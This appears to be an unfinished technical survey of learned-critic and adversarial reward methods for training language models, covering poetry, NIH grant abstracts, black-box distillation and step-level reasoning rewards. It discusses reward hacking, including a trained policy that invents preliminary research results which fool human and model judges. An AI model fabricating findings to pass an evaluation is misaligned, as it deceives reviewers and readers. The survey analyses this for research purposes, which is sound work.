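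A test with research-paper abstracts shows more clearly that a model can learn something from a critic that the prompt leaves out. Bou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. All 5,000 expert abstracts were medical or biomedical. When the model was trained with a 14-billion-parameter critic, the share of its abstracts that were biomedical rose to nearly 100%. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level. In a run with a fixed judge, the model instead ended up writing about a single topic.

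### Poems against expert poems

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry, a task with no verifier. They took about 40,000 English-language poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection and had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each, such as a request for a poem about a child's memory of a father leaving. The original poem served as the expert's answer. They set aside 256 poems for testing and used GPT-5 as the judge. It gave each poem a score, which they rescaled to 0–100, and in a separate test it chose the better of the model's poem and the expert's.

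| Policy size (parameters) | Wins before training (%) | Wins after SFT (%) | Wins after RARO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 |

At the largest size, RARO won about 64 of its 256 comparisons with the expert's poems, and SFT won about 15. The standard deviations are 2.6 and 1.4 points, so the choice of test poems can't explain the gap. RARO also had the higher average score, 77.3 against 65.4, but the expert's poems still beat RARO's about three-quarters of the time.

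Training was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated, and so did the score on validation poems, although it trended upward. Cai and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation score. They selected checkpoints similarly for every method, but this favours methods whose scores fluctuate, because it picks a peak.

GPT-5 alone compared the poems, without human readers, and its preferences may differ from those of people who read a lot of poetry. RARO's own critic also doesn't seem to be a strong judge of poetry. When the 7-billion-parameter critic ran a knockout tournament among the policy's answers, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4% with 16 candidates, but a tournament on poetry left the win rate unchanged at 25.0%. In a sample of its reasoning about two poems on sudden death, the critic produced literary phrases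 with little connection to either text. It may have learned what expert poems look like in general without learning to tell a good attempt from a slightly better one.

### Grant abstracts against real ones

Bou and colleagues built their grant task from records of NIH projects funded in the 2026 fiscal year. They chose recent projects so that the models were less likely to have seen the abstracts in pretraining. The policy, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, got only a project's title and had to write its abstract. The critic was the largest model in the same family, with 235 billion parameters. The researchers used about 20,000 titles with their real abstracts for training and held back 128 for testing.

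In the evaluation, a judge saw a title with the real abstract and a generated one, and had to identify the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose wrongly. A judge who can't tell the abstracts apart is fooled 50% of the time. The human judges all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were working towards one. Five frontier language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also served as judges, and the table gives their average fooling rate.

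| Source of the abstract | People fooled (%) | Language models fooled (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 44 | at most 4 |
| Policy after SFT | not tested | 4 ± 4 |
| Policy after RAL | 55 ± 9 | 35 ± 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 ± 9 | 1 ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 ± 8 | 1 ± 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 ± 7 | 0 ± 3 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. RAL's interval with human evaluators is 46% to 64%, which includes 50%, so the evaluators may have been guessing, and the result does not establish that RAL's abstracts looked more real than the real ones. The 11-point improvement over the untrained policy is also uncertain. If the untrained policy's interval is about as wide as RAL's, the interval for the improvement is roughly −2 to 24 points. An interval of ±9 points corresponds to about 120 independent judgments. If a few evaluators made most of the judgments, the true uncertainty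 is larger, because one person's habits would affect many answers.

The result with language-model judges is much firmer, since RAL fooled them 35% of the time, compared with 4% for SFT on the same abstracts. But the judges still identified RAL's abstract in about two-thirds of the comparisons, so they noticed differences that the human evaluators mostly missed. The fooling rate also went up and down as training continued. No people judged the SFT model's abstracts, so the human results can't show whether RAL beats imitation. The frontier models are a weaker comparison because they had no training on the NIH abstracts.

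### What a fooling rate measures

A fooling rate measures how hard it is to tell generated work from expert work. The human results suggest that this can be quite different from quality. People spotted the frontier models' abstracts more often than those of the untrained Qwen3 model, a much less capable system, probably because frontier models have a recognisable style that the evaluators used as a clue. A stronger scientist with an unusual writing style would also do badly on this test.

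The test also doesn't check whether an abstract is true. Given only a title about a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury, the trained policy wrote that preliminary studies had shown the nanomedicine to work better in mice than a leading drug candidate. The policy made up this result, but the abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. Bou and colleagues count hypotheses motivated by "purported preliminary findings" among the signs of more coherent scientific argument in the later abstracts.

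Funded abstracts often describe promising early results, so a critic trained on them may learn to reward such claims, which it can't check. The reward made the policy's text resemble the experts', as intended. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving both the policy and the critic real research results. The critic could then penalise claims that the results don't support, if it learns to compare them.

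A developer who wants proposals that are good, not just convincing, would need a different evaluation, such as having experienced grant reviewers score the research plans without knowing who wrote them. A fooling rate is more suitable when the goal is resemblance, as in copying the format and level of detail of a field's documents.

### When the expert is a stronger model

The expert can also be another language model. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. If the stronger model is available only through a paid service, developers usually get its text but not its token probabilities. The usual method is then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the text. *SODA* (2026), which introduces a later distillation method, describes this approach as simple, stable and widely adopted.

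Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced it with a critic. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as students. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The critic starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a score D. For an expert answer y_E and a student answer y_S to the same prompt, the critic minimises

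$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_E) - D(y_S)\big)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the expert's answer scores 2 points more than the student's, the loss is about 0.13. If the two scores are equal, it is about 0.69. The critic therefore trains on pairs, as in RARO, but it can score a single answer, as in RAL. The student's reward is its own answer's score. When Ye and colleagues trained the critic of a 3-billion-parameter student with the ordinary classifier loss instead, the student's rating on the chatbot prompts fell from 48.9 to 47.9, not far above the 47.5 of SFT.

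GAD also needs a warm-up. For one pass through the data, the student trains by SFT while the critic learns to tell the student's answers from the expert's. Without the student's warm-up, the critic could tell their answers apart too easily. Without the critic's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for SFT. Updating the critic throughout training also mattered. When the critic was fixed after its own training, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens within about 300 steps.

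GPT-4o produced these ratings by comparing each answer with its own reference answer, and a rating of 50 means the two were equally good. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. The scale is too compressed to show that a student has caught up with its teacher, although Ye and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Even the untrained student was within 1.7 points of GPT-5-Chat on these prompts and scored slightly higher than it on one of the other three test sets. The GAD student's answers were also about a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's, and the judge's instructions listed level of detail among the things to reward. In nearly all comparisons, however, human evaluators preferred GAD to SFT and to the untrained models more than half the time, so the improvement isn't only a matter of GPT-4o's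 preferences.

A team at Meta later reran GAD in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Qwen and a Llama student with three random seeds each and had three language models judge the results. Averaged over four test sets, GAD beat SFT under every judge, by 0.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen and 1.1 to 2.4 points for Llama, depending on the judge. In the original study, the averages work out to about 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama.

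Ma and colleagues also found that GAD's critic ranked the expert's answer above the student's 89% of the time on average in their first main run. A student can get nearly the same rating as its teacher while its answers remain easy to tell apart from the teacher's.

Their own contribution is a replay buffer for GAD. Half of each critic batch comes from the 4,096 most recent stored comparisons, which cover about 16 training steps. RAL's buffer covers 500 and RARO's the entire run. Replay does more than jog the critic's memory, because it changes the reward that an ideal critic learns. Let ρ be the probability that the expert gives an answer y, π the current policy's probability, h the average probability under the stored past policies, and λ the share of replayed answers. The ideal score is then

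$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{\rho(y)}{(1-\lambda)\,\pi(y) + \lambda\, h(y)} + c$$

where c is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO ignores it. Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the current policy does the reverse. Without replay, A scores 2.77 points more than B. If recent policies gave each answer half the time and half the batch is replayed, the gap is 2.01. The ranking is the same, but one unusual batch from the policy has less effect on the reward.

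Replay raised the average ratings by another 1.0 to 2.0 points over plain GAD, and the critic's accuracy fell below chance once in 748 updates instead of six times. Replay scored higher in all 24 comparisons of student, judge and test set, but these share prompts and models, so they are not independent. Ma and colleagues also prove that replay makes the learned reward more accurate, but the proof assumes that replay reduces noise by more than the bias it adds. A developer would want to know whether that assumption holds.

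Replay doesn't remove every source of instability. According to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), the main difficulty in GAD is converting the critic's scores into GRPO advantages. The same problem arises in RARO and RAL. In RARO, Cai and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation and rely on ties to produce equal rewards, while in RAL, Bou and colleagues keep the division and smooth the critic.

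## Step-level rewards learned from expert chains of thought

RARO and RAL score only the final answer. When the expert's reasoning is also available, a critic can evaluate the policy's reasoning and, in principle, reward sound steps and penalise faulty ones. Fanconi and colleagues built such a critic in R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning). They tested the method on GSM8K, MedReason and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question and subjects ranging from mathematics to law.

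### Sorting traces into good and bad

Expert traces contain no examples of bad reasoning, so R-AIRL takes them from the policy's traces, which it sorts by their final answers. A policy that already solves most of the problems writes a lot of sound reasoning, so if the critic treated everything the policy writes as bad, it would have to rely on style to tell the policy's traces from the expert's.

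Suppose a question asks how many pens there are in four boxes of six plus three loose pens. The expert writes 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 + 3 = 27. The expert's trace is a good example, and so is any policy trace that ends in 27, even if it adds 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 instead of multiplying. A trace that ends in any other number is a bad example.

Damaged copies of the expert's traces serve as additional bad examples. On GSM8K, a program flips the sign of an operation (24 − 3), changes a number slightly (4 × 6 = 25) or replaces the final answer with an earlier result (24). For the other two datasets, Fanconi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 write plausible arguments for the wrong options. The damaged traces look almost exactly like the expert's, so style does little to distinguish them.

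Some bad traces are labeled good this way. Examples are a trace that reaches 27 through two errors that cancel out and a blind guess on MMLU-Pro, which is right one time in ten.

### Turning a classifier into a reward

The critic starts from the same pretrained model as the policy. Fanconi and colleagues replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs one number for each token in the trace. Each number is the logit of D, the critic's estimate of the probability that the trace is good. They clip the logit to a fixed range and use it as the reward during training.

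Fanconi and colleagues compare three kinds of supervision. Sparse supervision uses only the last token's score, interval supervision uses scores at several points along the trace, and dense supervision uses every token's score. Even with sparse supervision, the critic processes all the reasoning before it scores the last token.

The critic first trains alone for 250 steps against the untrained policy. In each of the next 400 rounds, the method samples eight traces per question, updates the critic three times and updates the policy once with GRPO. The critic trains on examples from the 50 most recent batches, which guards against the kind of forgetting that Cai and colleagues saw without a replay buffer. The clipping range mattered little for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, where accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% across six settings, including no clipping.

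### Training results

Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on each of the three datasets. The table gives the share of test questions that each trained model answered correctly on one attempt. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.5 to ±2.6 percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | SFT (%) | Sparse (%) | Interval (%) | Dense (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
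| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 or 67.6 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

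Sparse rewards gave the best R-AIRL result in seven of the nine pairs, or six if the higher of the paper's two figures for dense training of Qwen2.5-7B on MedReason is correct. R-AIRL was promoted for its feedback on individual steps, but it usually did best when the policy got one score for the whole trace.

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of nine pairs if we pick the best kind of supervision for each pair after seeing the test results, but a developer would have to choose in advance. Sparse supervision alone also beat SFT in seven pairs, interval supervision in six and dense supervision in four. The count of seven is therefore accurate for sparse rewards but overstates how often step-level rewards beat SFT.

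R-AIRL's gains over SFT vary a lot. On GSM8K, sparse rewards beat SFT by about 14 to 16 points. On the other two datasets, R-AIRL's four wins were by at most 2.5 points even with the best supervision, a margin that the choice of test questions could explain. With Llama3.1-8B, R-AIRL did worse than SFT on both. Fanconi and colleagues also tried Qwen3-4B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, where SFT and every version of R-AIRL scored between 2% and 4.3%, too low to rank them.

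### Why scoring every token went wrong

Dense training cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%, less than half its accuracy with sparse training. Fanconi and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and detail, and they say dense training still has to solve the problem of mode collapse, in which a policy's outputs lose their variety.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from the labels. Only whole traces are labeled, so the critic has to infer the value of each token. If the policy writes eight traces that all begin "4 × 6 = 24" and six of them reach 27, that opening belongs to a good trace 75% of the time, and its ideal logit is about +1.1. If only two reach 27, the ideal logit falls to about −1.1, although the opening is still correct. The score reflects how likely the policy is to solve the problem, so a sound step can lose reward because of a later mistake.

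Small errors in the scores can also add up. The first version of the paper, *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, gives each token an advantage that sums its own reward and all later ones:

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, \tilde r(y_s)$$

Here r̃ is the reward after standardisation within the group, and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the weights in a long trace add up to almost 10, so a critic that scores every token 0.2 too high gives early tokens an extra advantage of nearly 2. For comparison, a verifier that passes half of a group gives advantages of +1 and −1.

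The critics' calibration fits this explanation. Calibration error measures how far the critic's stated probabilities are from the actual share of correct traces. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it was 45.2% for the dense critic and 8.3% for the sparse one. In the four pairs where the dense critic's error was more than 20 points higher than the sparse critic's, dense training scored 4.7 to 47.4 points lower than sparse training. In the other five pairs, the two scored within a point of each other. The policy's collapse could also cause the critic's calibration error, because a collapsing policy gives its critic strange examples to learn from.

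### Choosing among traces and finding errors

A critic can also help after training. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question, scored each by its average reward with more weight on later tokens, and kept the highest-scoring one. This beat picking a trace at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and kind of supervision. The exception was the sparse critic for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, which did 0.2 points worse than random.

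The dense critic improved selection by 11.1 points, almost as much as the sparse critic's 11.3, even though it had ruined Qwen2.5-7B's training on GSM8K. Both critics ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one about 70% of the time, which was enough to help selection.

A random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a developer could take the most common final answer among the 16 traces without a critic. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, this majority vote gained more than the critic in 13 of 18 combinations. Weighting each vote by the critic's score beat the plain vote in 15 of the 18, but by at most 2.2 points. Voting works only when some traces give the same answer, so a critic would have a bigger advantage on tasks where every answer is different, but Fanconi and colleagues did not test any such tasks.

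They also divided the traces into buckets of 15 tokens to check whether the scores show where a trace goes wrong. In the best case, the critic located the error to within 7 tokens 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. That could help a person reviewing long solutions, who could start reading near the suspected error. It's less useful as a training signal if the token scores are badly calibrated.

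### Is there a verifier in the method?

Although Fanconi and colleagues classify R-AIRL as learning from demonstrations only, it compares the final answers in the policy's traces with the expert's when sorting those traces, which is the same check that a verifier makes. Verifiable-reward training uses the result to reward the policy directly, whereas R-AIRL uses it to train the critic, whose scores then train the policy.

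One of their own experiments shows how much depends on this comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with interval supervision, adding one ingredient at a time:

| Critic's training examples | Policy accuracy (%) | Correct trace ranked above incorrect (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comparison of final answers | 31 | 62 |
| Comparison of final answers | 56 | 77 |
| Comparison, plus changed numbers | 58 | 78 |
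| Comparison, plus swapped answers | 56 | 84 |
| Comparison, plus flipped signs | 56 | 85 |

Comparing answers raised the policy's accuracy by 25 points. The damaged traces made the critic better at ranking but barely changed the policy. Without the comparison, the critic did not do much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The first version of the paper didn't use the comparison. Its policies sometimes did worse than SFT, and its critics gave the Qwen models no significant gain from selection. The later version also used larger critics and more critic updates, so the experiment in the table is better evidence of the comparison's effect than the difference between versions.

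Fanconi and colleagues also used correct answers to choose checkpoints, keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation questions for every method, including SFT. Where final answers can be compared, a developer could train on the comparison instead, which scored higher than R-AIRL in all nine pairs. R-AIRL adds a critic that can still score a new trace when nobody knows the answer.

Exact comparison with the expert's answer works here because GSM8K answers are numbers and MedReason answers are exam options. If the task were an essay on the causes of a war, none of the policy's essays would match the expert's word for word, so all of them would be treated as bad examples. The critic would then be in the same situation as in the table's first row, where the policy reached 31%.

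A language model could decide whether two essays reach the same conclusion. But a bad essay can reach the same conclusion as a good one, and two good historians may disagree. Similarly, if doctors recommend surgery to 80% of similar patients and medication to 20%, a policy that recommends each treatment exactly as often as they do would match a given doctor's choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so 32% of its traces would count as bad. The language model would also be a fixed judge, and the policy could learn to exploit its mistakes.

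Another replacement is a critic trained on expert final answers, like the one Cai and colleagues use, with its ties counted as agreement. In their mathematics runs, however, many of the answers that tied were probably wrong, and R-AIRL would then train its own critic on those errors.

Damaged expert essays may be the most practical option. A language model could make an essay worse by removing a piece of evidence or introducing a contradiction, with no need to compare conclusions. The first version of the R-AIRL paper, which did not compare answers, trained a critic on GSM8K with and without damaged traces. The damaged traces helped the critic separate correct from incorrect solutions and made its scores depend less on formatting. But it is harder to plant a definite error in an essay than in arithmetic, where a program can do it. A critic trained this way might also learn to detect only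 the flaws that someone thought to plant.

### Critics that openly keep the answer check

Two related methods also learn critics for reasoning steps but still rely on an answer check. In its main experiments, *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) samples solutions from the policy, uses those with correct final answers in place of expert traces, and trains a critic to tell them from the policy's current output.

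Their critic scores one reasoning step at a time and, unlike R-AIRL's, it includes the policy's probability, as in AIRL's original formula. Writing f for the learned score and π for the policy's probability of a step, the reward simplifies to

$$r = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = f - \log \pi$$

If two steps have the same f but the policy writes one 10% of the time and the other 1%, the rarer step gets a reward about 2.3 higher. This discourages the policy from repeating the steps it writes most often.

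The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trains on a weighted mix of the critic's reward and a verifier's verdict on the final answer. Jin and colleagues varied the weight and tested the result on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of Python tasks:

| Reward for the policy | MATH500 (%) | AMC (%) | MBPP, Python tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier only | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Half critic, half verifier | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
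| Critic only | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

On mathematics, the critic alone did better than the verifier alone and nearly as well as the mix. The AMC set has only 83 questions, so the mix's 4.8-point lead over the verifier there is four questions. Training with the critic alone still relied on the verifier to choose the critic's good examples, so it doesn't test training without a verifier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only tasks with answers that can be checked automatically.

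*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, as its reference. The method starts from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A program splits each trace into slices of about 320 tokens, trying to break where a new thought begins. The critic writes a short analysis of each slice, then labels the slice sound or unsound. The policy's reward is the share of slices labeled sound, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

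The critic first trains on judgments of soundness by OpenAI's o4-mini. It is then rewarded for telling DeepSeek-R1's slices from the policy's and, with half the weight, for verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was right. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.0% to 56.3% with a verifier alone and to 61.3% with the full method. Adding a critic that stayed fixed after its initial training gave 58.6%, and continuing to train it to distinguish the two sources of slices gave 60.2%. The reward for agreeing with the final answers added the remaining 1.1 points. These scores are averages over 30 runs on only 30 problems.

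Accuracy varied with slice length. It was 57.4% with slices of 160 tokens, above 61% with 320 to 560, and 56.5% with 1,120. Liu and colleagues suggest that short slices often contain no visible error and long ones nearly always contain one, so the critic gets too little variety in either case. R-AIRL's dense scores apply to single tokens, the shortest possible slices, which may be another reason they were hard to use. Liu and colleagues also average the slice scores, so the policy receives one score for the whole trace, as in R-AIRL's more successful sparse version. They acknowledge that averaging blurs the credit for individual steps.

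In one experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped the reward for the final answer. The policy stopped after three slices and was rewarded only by the critic's verdicts on them. Accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 56.3% for training on the verifier, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. They conclude that the method could extend to mathematical proofs. The 1.4-point difference is less than half a problem, so it's safer to say that the two did about equally well. Much of the critic's ability to recognize sound mathematics probably came from o4-mini, and a developer would need a comparable judge for essays or treatment plans.

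The same setup can also teach style. Liu and colleagues trained a critic to distinguish Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's, then used it to train a policy that never saw Gemini's traces. Ten students, seven of them PhD students, compared 200 slices of the policy's reasoning with Gemini's. They could tell the two apart 82.3% of the time before the policy was trained and 55.9% of the time afterwards, which is close to guessing.

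## Human reasoning traces that do not look like model output

Language models wrote most of the expert traces in the critic experiments so far. Traces written by people are harder to learn a reward from, because a written solution is a poor record of how the person found it. People usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and they leave out failed attempts and steps that seem obvious to them. A reasoning model does its work in the text, so its trace includes guesses, checks and restarts. People also use phrasing to which a model assigns low probability.

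### Measuring the mismatch

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) provides the most direct test. Volunteers, all former competitive problem solvers, wrote very detailed solutions to 50 contest-level mathematics problems, and the team then refined the solutions three times. The second version added headings such as "But wait..." where an approach had run into trouble, and the third started from simple special cases. The fourth grew out of the team's observation that a person who already knows the answer tends to state a conclusion before its support. A model might instead find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that another two are, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

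They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version and on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same Qwen family. They tested the resulting models on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

| Source of the 50 solutions | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy on one attempt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5 |
| People, version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0 |
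| People, version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9 |
| People, version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5 |
| Version 4, edited by a language model | 2,591 | 7.8 |
| Version 4, edited by a language model that saw 20 QwQ solutions | 1,367 | 10.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,444 | 19.3 |

After training on human solutions, the model did no better than the 5.4% it reached without fine-tuning when its prompt contained 20 of the QwQ solutions. Length can't explain much of this, since the human and QwQ solutions were similarly long. But 50 examples is very few, and even the QwQ solutions did not help smaller Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

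Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on thousands of solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The solutions were written either by humans or by the larger Gemma-2-27B. Before training, the loss (the average negative log-probability of a token) was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct ones, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. Test accuracy peaked at 17% after training on human solutions, 23% after training on the larger model's correct solutions, and 19% even after training on its solutions with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little from any of the mathematics data, probably because it already did well on those problems.

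In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and had language models write another 224 while playing the part of a student. In the passages with errors, they measured how well Qwen3-8B could predict each next step, using the highest probability it gave to any token in that step. The average was about 0.11 for the students' answers and 0.33 for the model-written answers. Because the student passages contain mistakes, these averages are weak evidence of how predictable an expert's correct step would be.

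The mismatch also affects fixed judges. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave exactly the same score as a human expert on 68% of the model-written answers but only 38% of the students' answers. A second human grader matched the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers.

### How the mismatch distorts a reward

Suppose a critic learns to tell expert solutions from the policy's. The experts are right 98% of the time and skip routine algebra 90% of the time. The policy is right 60% of the time and skips algebra 5% of the time. If the two features are independent, an ideal critic multiplies two ratios, one for each feature. Skipping algebra is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as common in expert solutions as in the policy's, and a wrong answer is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 times as common. The formula for the ideal critic converts the product of these ratios into the critic's output D.

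| Solution | Expert frequency ÷ policy frequency | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, skips algebra | 29.4 | 0.97 |
| Wrong, skips algebra | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Right, shows algebra | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, shows algebra | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The critic scores a wrong solution that skips the algebra three times as high as a correct one that shows it. The critic is doing what it was trained to do, because skipped algebra is better evidence than correctness of whether an expert wrote the solution. Retraining the critic would shrink this advantage once the policy skips algebra as often as the experts do, but by then the policy has stopped writing out steps that it may have needed to get the answer right.

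A reward based on the policy's own probabilities goes wrong differently. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a model π finds a solution y of n tokens to a problem x:

$$\text{Perp}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) points out that any written solution is only one of many valid ones, so a model can assign low probability to a correct solution. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The starting loss on these was 0.59, compared with 0.86 on correct human solutions, so a reward for low perplexity would rank the flawed solutions higher. Training on the flawed solutions alone left Gemma-2-2B with 8% accuracy.

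### Hiding the author from the critic

Scoring only final answers, as RARO and RAL do, removes most of the problem when answers are short, because a number like 204 looks the same whoever wrote it. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, the critic also read only the final code, because the human fixes came without reasoning. The policy's fixes still became no more accurate, so removing the trace doesn't guarantee that the critic learns to judge quality.

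An essay or story carries its author's style in the answer itself. Damani and colleagues warn that a critic reading raw text can base its judgment on verbosity, word choice or formatting. For stories, they had another model compress each text into a short description and gave the critic only the descriptions. When this critic was the only source of reward, the stories kept human-like features but did less well in comparisons with human stories than when the reward also included a judge's verdict.

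R-AIRL keeps the reasoning and labels policy traces that reach the expert's answer as good examples. With 100 expert traces, one damaged copy of each, and 100 policy traces of which 60 reach the expert's answer, text in the expert's style is good half the time (100 of 200) and text in the policy's style is good 60% of the time. A critic would therefore learn almost nothing useful from style. The drawback, as described earlier, is that somebody has to decide whether two answers agree.

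### Rewriting human traces

Another option is to have the model rewrite the expert's solution in its own words. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) shows the model each reference response, asks it to write its own version, and fine-tunes it on that version.

Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B rewrite human mathematics solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add nothing. Peak accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-9B, this beat the 34% from solutions that Gemma-2-27B wrote itself, so keeping the human content helped.

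The reason rewriting helped is less clear. Rewriting lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems too little to explain a gain of 7 points. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) also found that the length of model-written traces mattered more than their perplexity in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gain may have come from the rewriter spelling out steps that the human authors had skipped.

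Rewriting a human solution can't restore search steps that the writer left out. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the better of the two edits raised accuracy from 4.5% to 10.0%, about half the accuracy achieved with QwQ solutions. Mao and colleagues likewise found that changing the surface style did not close the gap between judging students' answers and judging models' answers.

A rewriter can also introduce errors. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a rewriter by reinforcement learning, checks each rewrite for consistency with the task, and falls back to the original demonstration if the check fails. Such a check is hard to automate for a treatment plan. The fallback also probably keeps the original wording on the problems the model handles worst. These are fine-tuning methods, so it is untested whether a critic trained on rewritten traces would judge reasoning better.

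### Matching actions instead of wording

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward a policy for taking the same steps as the expert and leave its private reasoning alone. They split each expert solution into steps. For each step, the policy sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons inside tags, and then writes the next step. Only that step earns a reward, which depends on how much of its text matches the expert's:

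$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

M is the number of matching elements in blocks that appear in both texts in the same order, and T is the combined length of the two texts. A malformed output gets −1.

The comparison is crude and can score a wrong step above a correct one. Suppose the problem is 3x + 5 = 17, the expert's next step is "3x = 12", and the program divides twice the number of matching characters by the total length of both steps. The wrong step "3x = 13" matches 6 characters and earns 12/14, or 0.86. The correct step "x = 4", which does two operations at once, matches 4 characters and earns 8/12, or 0.67. The reward therefore still depends on wording, though only the wording of the step itself.

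Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and averaged seven scores from four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on full reasoning traces | 16.6 |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity of each step, then verifiable rewards | 28.3 |

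The seven scores listed for step-level matching actually average 26.9, so one of the figures must be wrong. The gain over the untrained model is 2 to 3 points either way, but it depends on skipping prompts where all the sampled steps earn nearly the same reward. Without that filter, the average was 24.7, no better than before training.

Matching should work better when actions have a fixed form, such as a programming agent's commands. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step exercises and trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on them. When told which files to change, the model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. It fixed 5.8% before this training, and a model that another group had fine-tuned on different trajectories fixed 8.4%.

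The experts in all of these experiments were language models. Deng and colleagues say that the method needs expert work that splits cleanly into steps, and DeepSeek-R1 had numbered its steps. A human proof that skips three steps with the word "clearly" would be harder to split.

### Hints from a human solution

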